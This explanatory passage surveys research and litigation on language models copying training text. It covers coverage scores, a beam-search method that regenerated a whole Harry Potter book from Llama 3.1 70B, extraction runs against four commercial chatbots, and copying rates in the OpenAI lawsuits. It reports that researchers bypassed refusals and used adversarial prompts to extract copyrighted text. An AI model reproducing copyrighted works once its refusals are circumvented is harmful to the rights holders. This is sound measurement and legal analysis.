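The table gives coverage at the 0.1 percent threshold, with 50-token prefixes. Llama 3.1 70B memorized more than any other model in the study. Llama 1 65B and Pythia 12B were also trained on Books3. Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether Qwen 2.5 72B was.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.27% | 34.83% | 58.21% | 0.41% |
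| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.77% | 73.60% | 26.86% | 1.45% |
| *1984* | 81.19% | 67.27% | 30.59% | 1.88% |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.69% | 19.78% | 10.59% | 0.07% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.06% | 11.90% | 5.84% | 0.66% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.14% | 1.47% | 0.84% | 0.27% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 2.71% | 1.39% | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.38% | 0.36% |

The table overrepresents heavily memorized books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 percent. The most memorized books are generally famous, but some famous books, such as *Fifty Shades of Grey*, are not heavily memorized. Models also differ in which books they memorized most. Llama 1 65B had memorized about twice as much of *The Great Gatsby* as of the Harry Potter book, while for Qwen it was the other way around. Pythia trained on the same files as the Llama models and had memorized hardly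 any of these books, so we can't tell whether a model can reproduce a book just from its presence in the training data.

Results can vary just as much within one author's work. The sample includes three books by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was zero for *The Beautiful Struggle*, 0.9 percent for *The Water Dancer* and 14.3 percent for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorization, because each book would need its own test against each model.

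Small differences between barely memorized books mean little, because much of what the models could reproduce from them was copyright notices, publishers' addresses, author biographies and lists of page numbers, text that also appears in many other places. The researchers confirmed this kind of effect with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that didn't train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce text from only four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which contained widely copied quotations, such as a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

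Coverage also depends on what the file contains besides the main text. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically the whole novel *1984*, but coverage of the Books3 copy is 81 percent, partly because that copy includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized.

### Regenerating a book from its first words

High coverage doesn't mean that a user could extract a book by this method. To get half of the text as suffixes, the user would have to supply the other half as prefixes. Some suffixes would take about a thousand attempts, and without a copy of the book the user couldn't tell which attempt was right.

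Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to make Llama 3.1 70B write out the first Harry Potter book on its own. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence. The model generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search with eight candidates. They added each new piece to the prompt for the next one. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, they dropped the oldest text, so from then on the prompt contained only the model's own output.

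The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Its similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.992 when compared word by word and 0.934 when compared sentence by sentence, because one altered word makes a whole sentence differ. Most differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for the British "Mum", and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. A line in which Hagrid talks about returning Sirius's motorbike matches the wording of editions printed before 2004, though it first appeared to be invented.

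The model tended to signal the end of the text whenever it finished a chapter, so the researchers' program helped it continue by removing that signal and inserting the next chapter heading. The researchers needed nine tries to get the whole book, including early ones to debug the program. But beam search involves no chance, so the successful run is repeatable. The program produced identical text on two different sets of graphics processors.

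The same program worked less well on "The Case for Reparations", an essay in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model produced an almost exact copy of the first 68 percent of the essay, about 10,000 words, from its 19-word opening sentence. The program failed on *Sandman Slim*. Given the novel's first paragraph, the model wrote a new story that used some of the novel's characters and then began repeating the paragraph. Prompting it with two pages of the novel didn't help.

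These three outcomes match what we would expect from coverage, although three texts are too few to determine how high coverage must be before a book can be regenerated. The researchers describe the Harry Potter result as an extreme case, but it proves that a model can contain a whole modern novel in a form that a short program can extract.

### Near-verbatim recall

Outsiders can't run beam search on commercial models such as OpenAI's and Google's because they can only send prompts and read the replies. The replies may contain long copied passages, small copying errors, repeated pages and new text, so a single similarity score for the whole output would be hard to interpret.

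Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, introduced a measure for such output. *Near-verbatim recall* is the share of a book's words that appear, in order and in long near-exact blocks, in what the model wrote. A computer calculates it as follows:

1. Split the book and the output into words. Find the longest run of words that occurs in both, then search for the next longest runs before and after it, and so on. This gives a list of exact matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
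2. Merge neighboring blocks if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text. Then discard blocks of fewer than 20 words.
3. Merge the remaining blocks if no more than ten unmatched words separate them. Then discard blocks of fewer than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left, and divide by the number of words in the book.

Both merging steps also require the gap to be similar in length in the two texts, so that the program doesn't join unrelated passages. Words inside a gap never count as copied.

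Suppose a short book has 1,000 words and a model's output matches it in five places:

| Block | Words of the book | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–60 | 60 |
| B | 62–130 | 69 |
| C | 139–180 | 42 |
| D | 401–490 | 90 |
| E | 700–711 | 12 |

The model changed one word between A and B, so the first merge joins them into a block with 129 matching words. C is eight words after that block, too far for this step, and E is too short to keep. Assuming the model also wrote about eight words of its own before C, the second merge adds C to the block, which now has 171 matching words. D is far from everything else and has fewer than 100 words, so the program discards it. Near-verbatim recall is 171 divided by 1,000, or 17.1 percent. Adding up all five blocks would have given 27.3 percent.

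Block D shows how cautious the measure is. A run of 90 matching words is more than twice as long as the usual threshold for extraction, and in distinctive prose it would be strong evidence of memorization. Ahmed and colleagues are willing to miss runs like this to avoid counting chance matches. They also count a passage only once if the model repeats it, and may miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

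Exact search failed on a copied page in which a model had replaced every tenth word. Near-verbatim recall merges the nine-word runs and counts 90 percent of the page. But it would miss a page in which the model replaced three words in a row after every 15. The gaps would be too wide for the first merge to join the runs, and the first filter would discard each run as too short. The score would be zero, even though five-sixths of the words were the same.

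The measure divides the amount of copied text by the length of the book, which suits an author who wants to know how much of a novel the model reproduced. An editor checking a suspect report against its likely source would need to divide by the length of the report instead. Ten copied pages are a small part of a long book but a quarter of a forty-page report.

### Four commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or signaled the end of the book, or until they reached their request limit. They supplied no other text from the book.

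Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their refusals. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, including the cost of the requests to continue.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
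| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The longest block, 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, would fill more than 30 pages of a typical paperback. The model had not refused anything, and the whole run cost less than three dollars.

GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The model refused to continue past the end of that chapter. In a separate experiment, the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, and they got more of the memorized text. The low score is therefore at least partly due to the refusal.

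As with the open models, the results for other books varied widely. Most runs had a near-verbatim recall of 10 percent or less, but a low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3 percent, or about 3,700 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 percent of four books: the Harry Potter book, *1984*, and two in the public domain, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

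High recall doesn't guarantee a clean copy. Claude's output for *The Great Gatsby* contained 97.5 percent of the novel but also repeated long stretches of it. Recall ignores anything extra in the output, including new text that borrows a book's plot and characters, so GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero when it wrote its own version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*.

As a negative control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. As expected, none of the models continued the opening closely enough for the researchers to go on to the second stage. This supports their claim that the copied text came from training, but the check is limited because the models never produced a long output for this book that could be tested for near-verbatim recall. All four models also failed the first stage with *The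 Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3, so a failure at this stage doesn't show that a model never trained on a book.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the models. They tested only 13 books besides the control, and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. For most books they report only the run that extracted the most text, and they tuned the settings separately for each model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall of the Harry Potter book changed considerably with the settings, and the best settings for that book weren't always the best for others. The results show that these models could reproduce large parts of certain books in 2025, but not how much a typical book is at risk or which company's model had memorized the most.

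### A coverage score built from five-word matches

The minimum match length can determine whether a book-level score is meaningful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Its measure and the one Cooper and colleagues use are both called coverage, but they work very differently.

In the experiments, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were fine-tuned on an author's books and then tested on books they had not seen during fine-tuning. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, GPT-4o wrote a detailed summary about half as long. The fine-tuned model then expanded each summary into prose in the author's style 100 times. A word of the book counted as covered if it was in a run of five or more words that also appeared in any of these outputs, after removing five-word runs already in the prompt.

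Cooper, who also worked on the two book studies above, argues that this procedure is invalid. Five words are too few to rule out coincidence, especially when a model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summary also supplies names, events and distinctive words in the right order, so a model can rebuild a short phrase without having memorized it. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, reported coverage was 20 to 51 percent even though no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

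The paper didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have been a good check. It did fine-tune the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, and described the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test. If 19.4 percent is close to zero, a similar score in the main experiments can't be evidence that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

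Cooper finds it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorized text, and no summary could explain the paper's longest unbroken match in a single output, which was around 460 words. But without a proper control or the lengths of the matches, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is memorization. Near-verbatim recall would have discarded the short matches at the first filter.

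The two kinds of result also differ in what a reader could do with them. Llama 3.1 70B produced a readable Harry Potter book from a few words, whereas the covered fragments in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are scattered through thousands of outputs, and a reader would need a copy of the book to put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 per book.

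### Long continuations of ordinary web pages

The book studies mostly tested for copying where researchers expected to find it. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) ran a long-text test on more ordinary material in *Fine PT-PT Web*. They had built a 41-billion-token corpus from archived web pages in European Portuguese, mainly news and blogs, and wanted to know whether AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on an early version of the corpus, had memorized it.

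The researchers sampled documents, cut each to at most 4,096 tokens and split it in half. The model received the first half and used greedy decoding to write a continuation as long as the second half. The researchers mainly measured how many consecutive words matched the original, starting from the first generated word. They ran 1,000 prompts on each of four models: AMALIA, EuroLLM 9B (which AMALIA's developers started from), Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

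In more than 99 percent of cases, the model matched six or fewer words before it diverged. The average was below one word for every model. The longest match was 26 words, from a standard medical definition of high blood pressure with the usual limits of 140 and 90, which a model could produce from general knowledge. EuroLLM had not had the extra training on this corpus, but its average and longest match were about the same as AMALIA's, so the extra training caused no visible increase in copying.

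Counting matching words only from the start of a continuation can miss extensive copying. A model that changed the first word and then copied the next thousand would score zero, even though its near-verbatim recall could be almost 100 percent. Vinagre and colleagues also computed BLEU scores for the whole continuation, which would have revealed this. For 99 percent of AMALIA's continuations, the score based on runs of up to four words was about 0.17 or lower, and the highest was 0.33. Copies of most of a document must therefore have been very rare or absent, though a copied paragraph in a long continuation might not have raised the score much.

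These results are consistent with the book studies. The Portuguese test used much smaller models than Llama 3.1 70B and sampled pages from a corpus with most duplicates removed, whereas famous novels exist in many copies and are widely quoted online. A model can reproduce nearly all of one novel but continue almost no ordinary web pages for more than a few words.

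## How often models copy in ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot want a cover letter, an explanation or a story, and aren't trying to extract training data. Published figures for copying in ordinary use include 15 percent and 0.00012 percent, but these measure very different things.

### Replies to everyday requests

In 2024, Aerni and colleagues wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including satire, book reviews, tutorials and persuasive essays. One prompt was "Write a travel blog post about Rwanda", and many others were story ideas and questions from Reddit. They sent the prompts to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that have since been replaced by newer ones. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for wording from the replies.

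The overlap rate is the share of a reply's characters that fall within strings of 50 or more characters that also appear exactly in the web text. Fifty characters is only eight or nine English words. The average rate ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 to more than 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus, and was above 10 percent for every Claude and Llama model. The researchers found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations between users and older models, so the results don't depend on their choice of prompts.

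The overlap rate counts common phrases as well as rare ones, so some of this overlap is harmless. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people have written independently. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages.

As a human baseline, Aerni and colleagues collected human-written stories and explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all newer than the models' training data. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three groups, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5 percent. But human film reviews averaged above 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80 percent, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites.

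Models' explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as their creative writing. The encyclopedia articles they wrote had an average overlap of more than 27 percent, but half of their stories for Reddit prompts had none.

The researchers also asked the models to write news articles about real events from before and after the models' training cutoffs. Articles about the earlier events overlapped almost twice as much with the researchers' web text, which they take as a sign of memorization. But that text predated the later events, so it contained no reports of them to match. A human reporter's articles might therefore show some of the same difference.

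Long copies were rare. About 2.5 percent of replies contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. A few replies consisted almost entirely of existing text, often joined from several sources.

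Asking models not to reproduce existing text reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. When the researchers added this instruction, average overlap fell from about 16 to 6 percent for the Llama models and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models, but some replies still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The *Times* lawsuit has produced a much larger sample of ordinary use, 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over. The court is now hearing the case together with suits by other news publishers. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

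In the news publishers' case, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that its expert searched the conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012 percent. OpenAI (2026) filed a memorandum with the same title in a related case brought by book authors. The table combines the figures from both memoranda as OpenAI reports them, including the rates it attributes to its opponents' experts.

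| Who counted | Works | Rate | One case per |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All the news publishers | 0.00012% | 830,000 conversations |
| Publishers' experts | *The New York Times* and Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Publishers' experts | Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Publishers' experts | Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| Publishers' experts | *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 50 million |
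| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
| Authors' side | Books | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

These rates can't all come from the same sample. One case in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005 percent. The rate for *The Intercept* is lower, so it must come from a larger sample. The authors' side, for example, found 31 cases in 108 million conversations.

The copies were short. OpenAI reports that the longest verbatim passages identified from news articles were 29 and 43 words long. It also reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies from books. Twelve of these had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

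The logs show what ChatGPT outputs with its safeguards on, which may be much less than its models have memorized. OpenAI trains the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and checks outputs against an index of training passages that were easy to regurgitate in its own tests. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced this filter. Together with the 20 million, these total 108 million, the size of the authors' sample. If the authors' side searched these two sets, most of its sample predates the filter, yet it found very few copies. The two sides may have used different criteria, though, so comparing their rates is a poor test of the filter.

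### Deliberate tests by both sides

Both sides also tried to make the models copy news articles, and again the figures come from OpenAI. Its expert tested the models on 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. That is a small sample for something this rare, because even if every output were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.004 percent, more than 30 times the rate in the logs.

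The expert then used adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, on 19 articles. More than 9,400 of these prompts extracted an average of 2.3 percent of each article's content.

Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models or settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't access. They got the models to reproduce parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of these publishers' works. From each partly reproduced work, they extracted less than 4.4 percent of the text on average.

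These percentages can still amount to a lot of copying. The *Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and 1 percent of those would be 60,000. An average of 4.4 percent could also include a few articles that the models reproduced almost completely.

### The dispute over deleted logs

The publishers say the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and that it continued to delete logs after the court ordered it to preserve them. They also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations they had requested for the sample with others. They want the court to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic"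 copying.

OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices in a large lawsuit, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The selection of conversations is a bigger weakness in OpenAI's figure than their number. With 24 cases, chance alone gives a range of about 15 to 36. The rate is about right if the missing conversations resemble the remaining ones, but if they contained more copying, it is too low, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

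The publishers' request was still pending in September. PPC Land reports that they are holding back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on the request. The court had also not ruled on summary judgment by November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Why 15 percent and 0.00012 percent don't conflict

Aerni and colleagues measured the share of characters that overlap, while OpenAI's expert compared the number of copies with the number of conversations. Aerni and colleagues' 2024 study also counted matches as short as eight or nine words, whereas OpenAI describes the typical copy from a book as a few dozen words long. This difference in length alone explains much of the gap, since only 0.01 percent of replies in the 2024 study contained a match of 1,000 characters.

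The reference texts also differed. Aerni and colleagues compared replies with ten terabytes of web pages, while OpenAI's expert compared replies with the publishers' works, about 10.8 million articles according to PPC Land. If an average article has 5,000 characters, those articles total roughly 54 gigabytes, or about half a percent of the size of the web text.

If a 2,000-character reply contains four separate 60-character strings that appear somewhere on the web, its overlap rate is 12 percent. A million conversations with replies like this would average 12 percent overlap, but if none of the strings came from the publishers' articles, the copying rate measured in the lawsuit would be zero.

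A tiny rate can also produce many copies. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.00012 percent would mean about 1,200 copies a week, or 62,000 a year, from these publishers alone. Someone who had ten conversations a day would get a copy about once every 230 years.

The average also includes many conversations that have nothing to do with news. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers had admitted that more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000 conversations, and 24 copies would be more than 1 percent of them. This estimate is rough because it relies on OpenAI's description of what the publishers admitted, but it shows how much the rate depends on which conversations are counted.

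### Research papers by current models

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (October 2026) tested newer models on a longer task. Their paper, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, is mainly about the style of AI-written research papers, but they also checked for copying. They gave models the titles and abstracts of real language technology papers from 2019 and 2026, and asked them to write a paper of about 6,400 words for each. They then looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in the body of the real paper but not in its abstract.

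The table shows the share of 13-word runs in the models' first drafts that matched the real paper.

| Model | 2019 papers | 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27% | 0.08% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6-sol | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06% | 0.02% |

GPT-6-sol's drafts averaged about 5,900 words, so a rate of 0.03 percent is about two matching runs per paper. The longest matches were mostly reference list entries, the paper titles given to the models, and a widely published table of dataset statistics. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's higher rate comes from near-copies of the abstract, which their filter missed because the line breaks and hyphens differed.

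The models had probably trained on many of the 2019 papers, yet they reproduced hardly any of the papers' text when given only a title and abstract. This is good evidence that current models don't usually copy the obvious source when asked for a long text on a subject. However, Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each draft only with its source paper and one unrelated paper, so they would have missed a paragraph copied from anywhere else.

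### Text from a web search

A chatbot can also copy text it has never memorized. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT searches the web, the software turns the user's question into a search query, chooses pages and selects excerpts for the model to use in its reply. If the model repeats a sentence from an excerpt, the sentence came from the page and needn't be in the model's weights. Publishers call this use of web pages "grounding".

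Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining regurgitation* that a copied sentence looks the same whether the model memorized it or the chatbot found it through a search. To tell which happened, a tester can check whether the chatbot ran a search, or repeat the prompt with searching turned off. If the text comes from an article published after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorized it from that article.

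OpenAI says ChatGPT limits how many words from one source can appear in a reply. But a low rate of regurgitation is no evidence of how well this limit works, because a model can copy text from search results without having memorized it.

Training on articles and using them in web searches also raise different legal questions. OpenAI argues that both are fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in October that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't.

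### How courts may use extraction rates

OpenAI uses the low rates to argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace the publishers' articles. It compares the 4.4 percent that the publishers' experts extracted with the 16 percent of a book that experts obtained from Google Books' search snippets. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google's service was fair use.

US courts haven't decided whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Cooper and the law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented AI companies in copyright cases, argue that existing law gives little guidance. They think courts applying current law will most likely decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy.

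Under such a test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, since a short program can extract the book from the model using its opening words. The evidence against OpenAI's models is weaker. OpenAI reports that the authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which supplied passages from the books. The longest continuous passage the prompts produced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the novel.

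In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights organization, finding that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. If the weights themselves are a copy, OpenAI can't defend them by showing that users rarely see the text. But the lyrics in the German case had appeared in ChatGPT's outputs, so it is less clear how the court would treat memorized text that nobody has extracted.

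## How copying grows with model size and repetition

Early studies found that copying rises steadily with model size and with the amount of repeated text developers leave in the training corpus. Later experiments confirmed this and also found that a model memorizes the same passage less if the rest of the corpus is larger.

### The log-linear trends

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* measured how copying changed with size in four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. In the sample that gave rare and heavily repeated text equal weight, the share of passages that a model could complete rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The results lay almost exactly on a line, though four models is a small sample.

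Researchers call this relation log-linear, because the rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

rate = a + b × log₁₀ N

Multiplying N by a given factor always adds the same number of percentage points. If b is 19, doubling the size adds 5.7 points, whether the model grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 3 to 6 billion. The trend can't continue forever, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40 percent of the passages, and a line with this slope would pass 100 percent at about 1.9 trillion parameters.

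How much copying grows with model size also depends on the sample. When the researchers drew passages uniformly from the Pile and gave the models 950 tokens of each, the smallest model completed 4 percent of the passages and the largest 7 percent. The rate rose only about 1.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, so the larger models seem to have copied more than the smaller ones mainly on repeated text.

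Copying also rose with the logarithm of the prompt length and of the number of copies. Between 50 and 450 tokens, each doubling of the prompt length added about 10 points to the largest model's copying rate. The researchers grouped passages by how often they occurred, from 2 to about 900 times. On a log-linear trend, going from 10 copies to 20 raises the rate as much as going from 100 to 200.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that copying rose much more steeply with repetition when models generated text freely. A 100-character string that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If copying had been proportional to the number of occurrences, it would have appeared only ten times as often.

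This test measured how often a string appears in free output, and each extra copy added more than the last. The log-linear test measured the share of passages that a model can complete, and each extra copy added less. These results are compatible because the share can't exceed 100 percent and so has to level off, while the frequency starts extremely low and can rise from one in a billion to one in a million and still be rare. In both tests, the models rarely reproduced text that occurred only once in the training data.

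### Repeated text is often easy text

These studies did not control which passages were repeated. The most copied text on the web includes licenses, page templates and lists, which are also easy to predict. A model might therefore complete a passage because it is simple, and the result would be wrongly attributed to the number of copies.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that copying did not always increase with repetition in T5, a family of Google models trained to fill in missing words. T5 completed at least 6.2 percent of the passages that occurred 138 to 158 times, but less than 5.1 percent of those that occurred 159 to 196 times. Most passages in the first group turned out to be blank space.

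Separating the two effects requires inserting new text into the training data and controlling the number of copies. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, did this with partly trained Pythia models. They continued training on the original corpus and added 256-token passages from web pages newer than that corpus. A control model got the same training without the new passages. They then prompted the models with pieces of each passage and recorded the longest stretch that greedy decoding reproduced correctly.

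Pythia 2.8B reproduced longer stretches of passages after 20 exposures than the smaller Pythia 160M did after 40. Both models also memorized more when they first saw the passages later in training. Huang and colleagues conclude that models better at predicting language are also better at memorizing it.

They also inserted versions of the passages with the tokens shuffled. With one exception, the models memorized these less well than the originals after the same number of exposures. Ordinary wording is therefore easier to memorize than nonsense, so a study that doesn't control for wording can overstate or understate the effect of repetition.

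Huang and colleagues also doubt that models memorize passages they have seen only once. They looked at rare passages that Pythia 6.9B could complete and found that 54 percent followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another 21 percent were variants of other text in the corpus, 17 percent continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and the rest combined common phrases. When they inserted a new passage once in a training batch of 128 passages, the model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of it on average. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which a single passage has even less effect. The experiment doesn't rule out memorization from one exposure in much larger models.

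### Hubble

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled experiment so far, *Hubble*. They trained eight main models from scratch, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of each corpus (with and without inserted text). The smaller corpus is part of the larger one, so both contain the same kind of text.

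The inserted text included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chats and exam questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned most items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed any corpus documents that already contained some of this text, so that the counts would be right. Together, the copies made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

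The number of copies was random, so passages with 64 copies are on average no simpler than passages with none. The table shows how well a tester could tell inserted items from items that were not in the training data, using only how well the model predicts them. The score is the probability that the model predicts a randomly chosen inserted item better than a randomly chosen item that was not in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

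| Copies in the corpus | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One copy of a passage had almost no detectable effect, while 64 copies had an unmistakable one. But a model can predict a passage unusually well and still be unable to reproduce it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus predicted Wikipedia passages significantly better with 4 copies, but a test of verbatim memorization showed a difference only with 16 or more.

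The larger models memorized more in every test at the same number of copies, and needed fewer copies before memorization was measurable. Wei and colleagues didn't fit a formula to these results, so there is no Hubble slope to compare with GPT-Neo's 19 points.

Corpus size had the opposite effect. In nearly all tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this *dilution* and conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Sixteen copies in the smaller corpus are as frequent as 80 in the larger one. An experiment with only two corpus sizes can't show that these would be memorized equally well, but it does show that a count of copies means little unless the corpus size is known.

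Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the text only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same copies were spread throughout training.

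Wei and colleagues recommend that developers put sensitive text early in training. This can protect only part of a corpus, because some text has to come last. They also describe their tests as lower bounds, so a better method may still extract text that a model appears to have forgotten.

### Removing duplicates

A developer can also reduce repetition by deleting duplicates from the corpus. The most striking duplicate in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) is a 61-word sentence about wedding designs. It occurs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, even though C4's developers had already tried to remove duplicates.

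Lee and colleagues tested two methods for removing duplicate text. The first finds every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and removes the repeats. The second finds pairs of documents that share most of their 5-grams and have a small edit distance, and removes one of each pair. This second method can catch pages that differ only in a few details, such as advertisements for flights from Halifax to Basel and from Maui to Dubrovnik.

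Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a corpus and on two deduplicated versions of it, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9 percent of the generated tokens were in runs of 50 or more copied from the training data. The figure was 0.14 percent for the model trained without exact repeated passages and 0.19 percent for the one trained without near-duplicate documents. Deduplication didn't make the models worse at predicting new text. Kandpal and colleagues found that the model trained without exact duplicates output about one-twentieth as much training text as the one trained on the original corpus.

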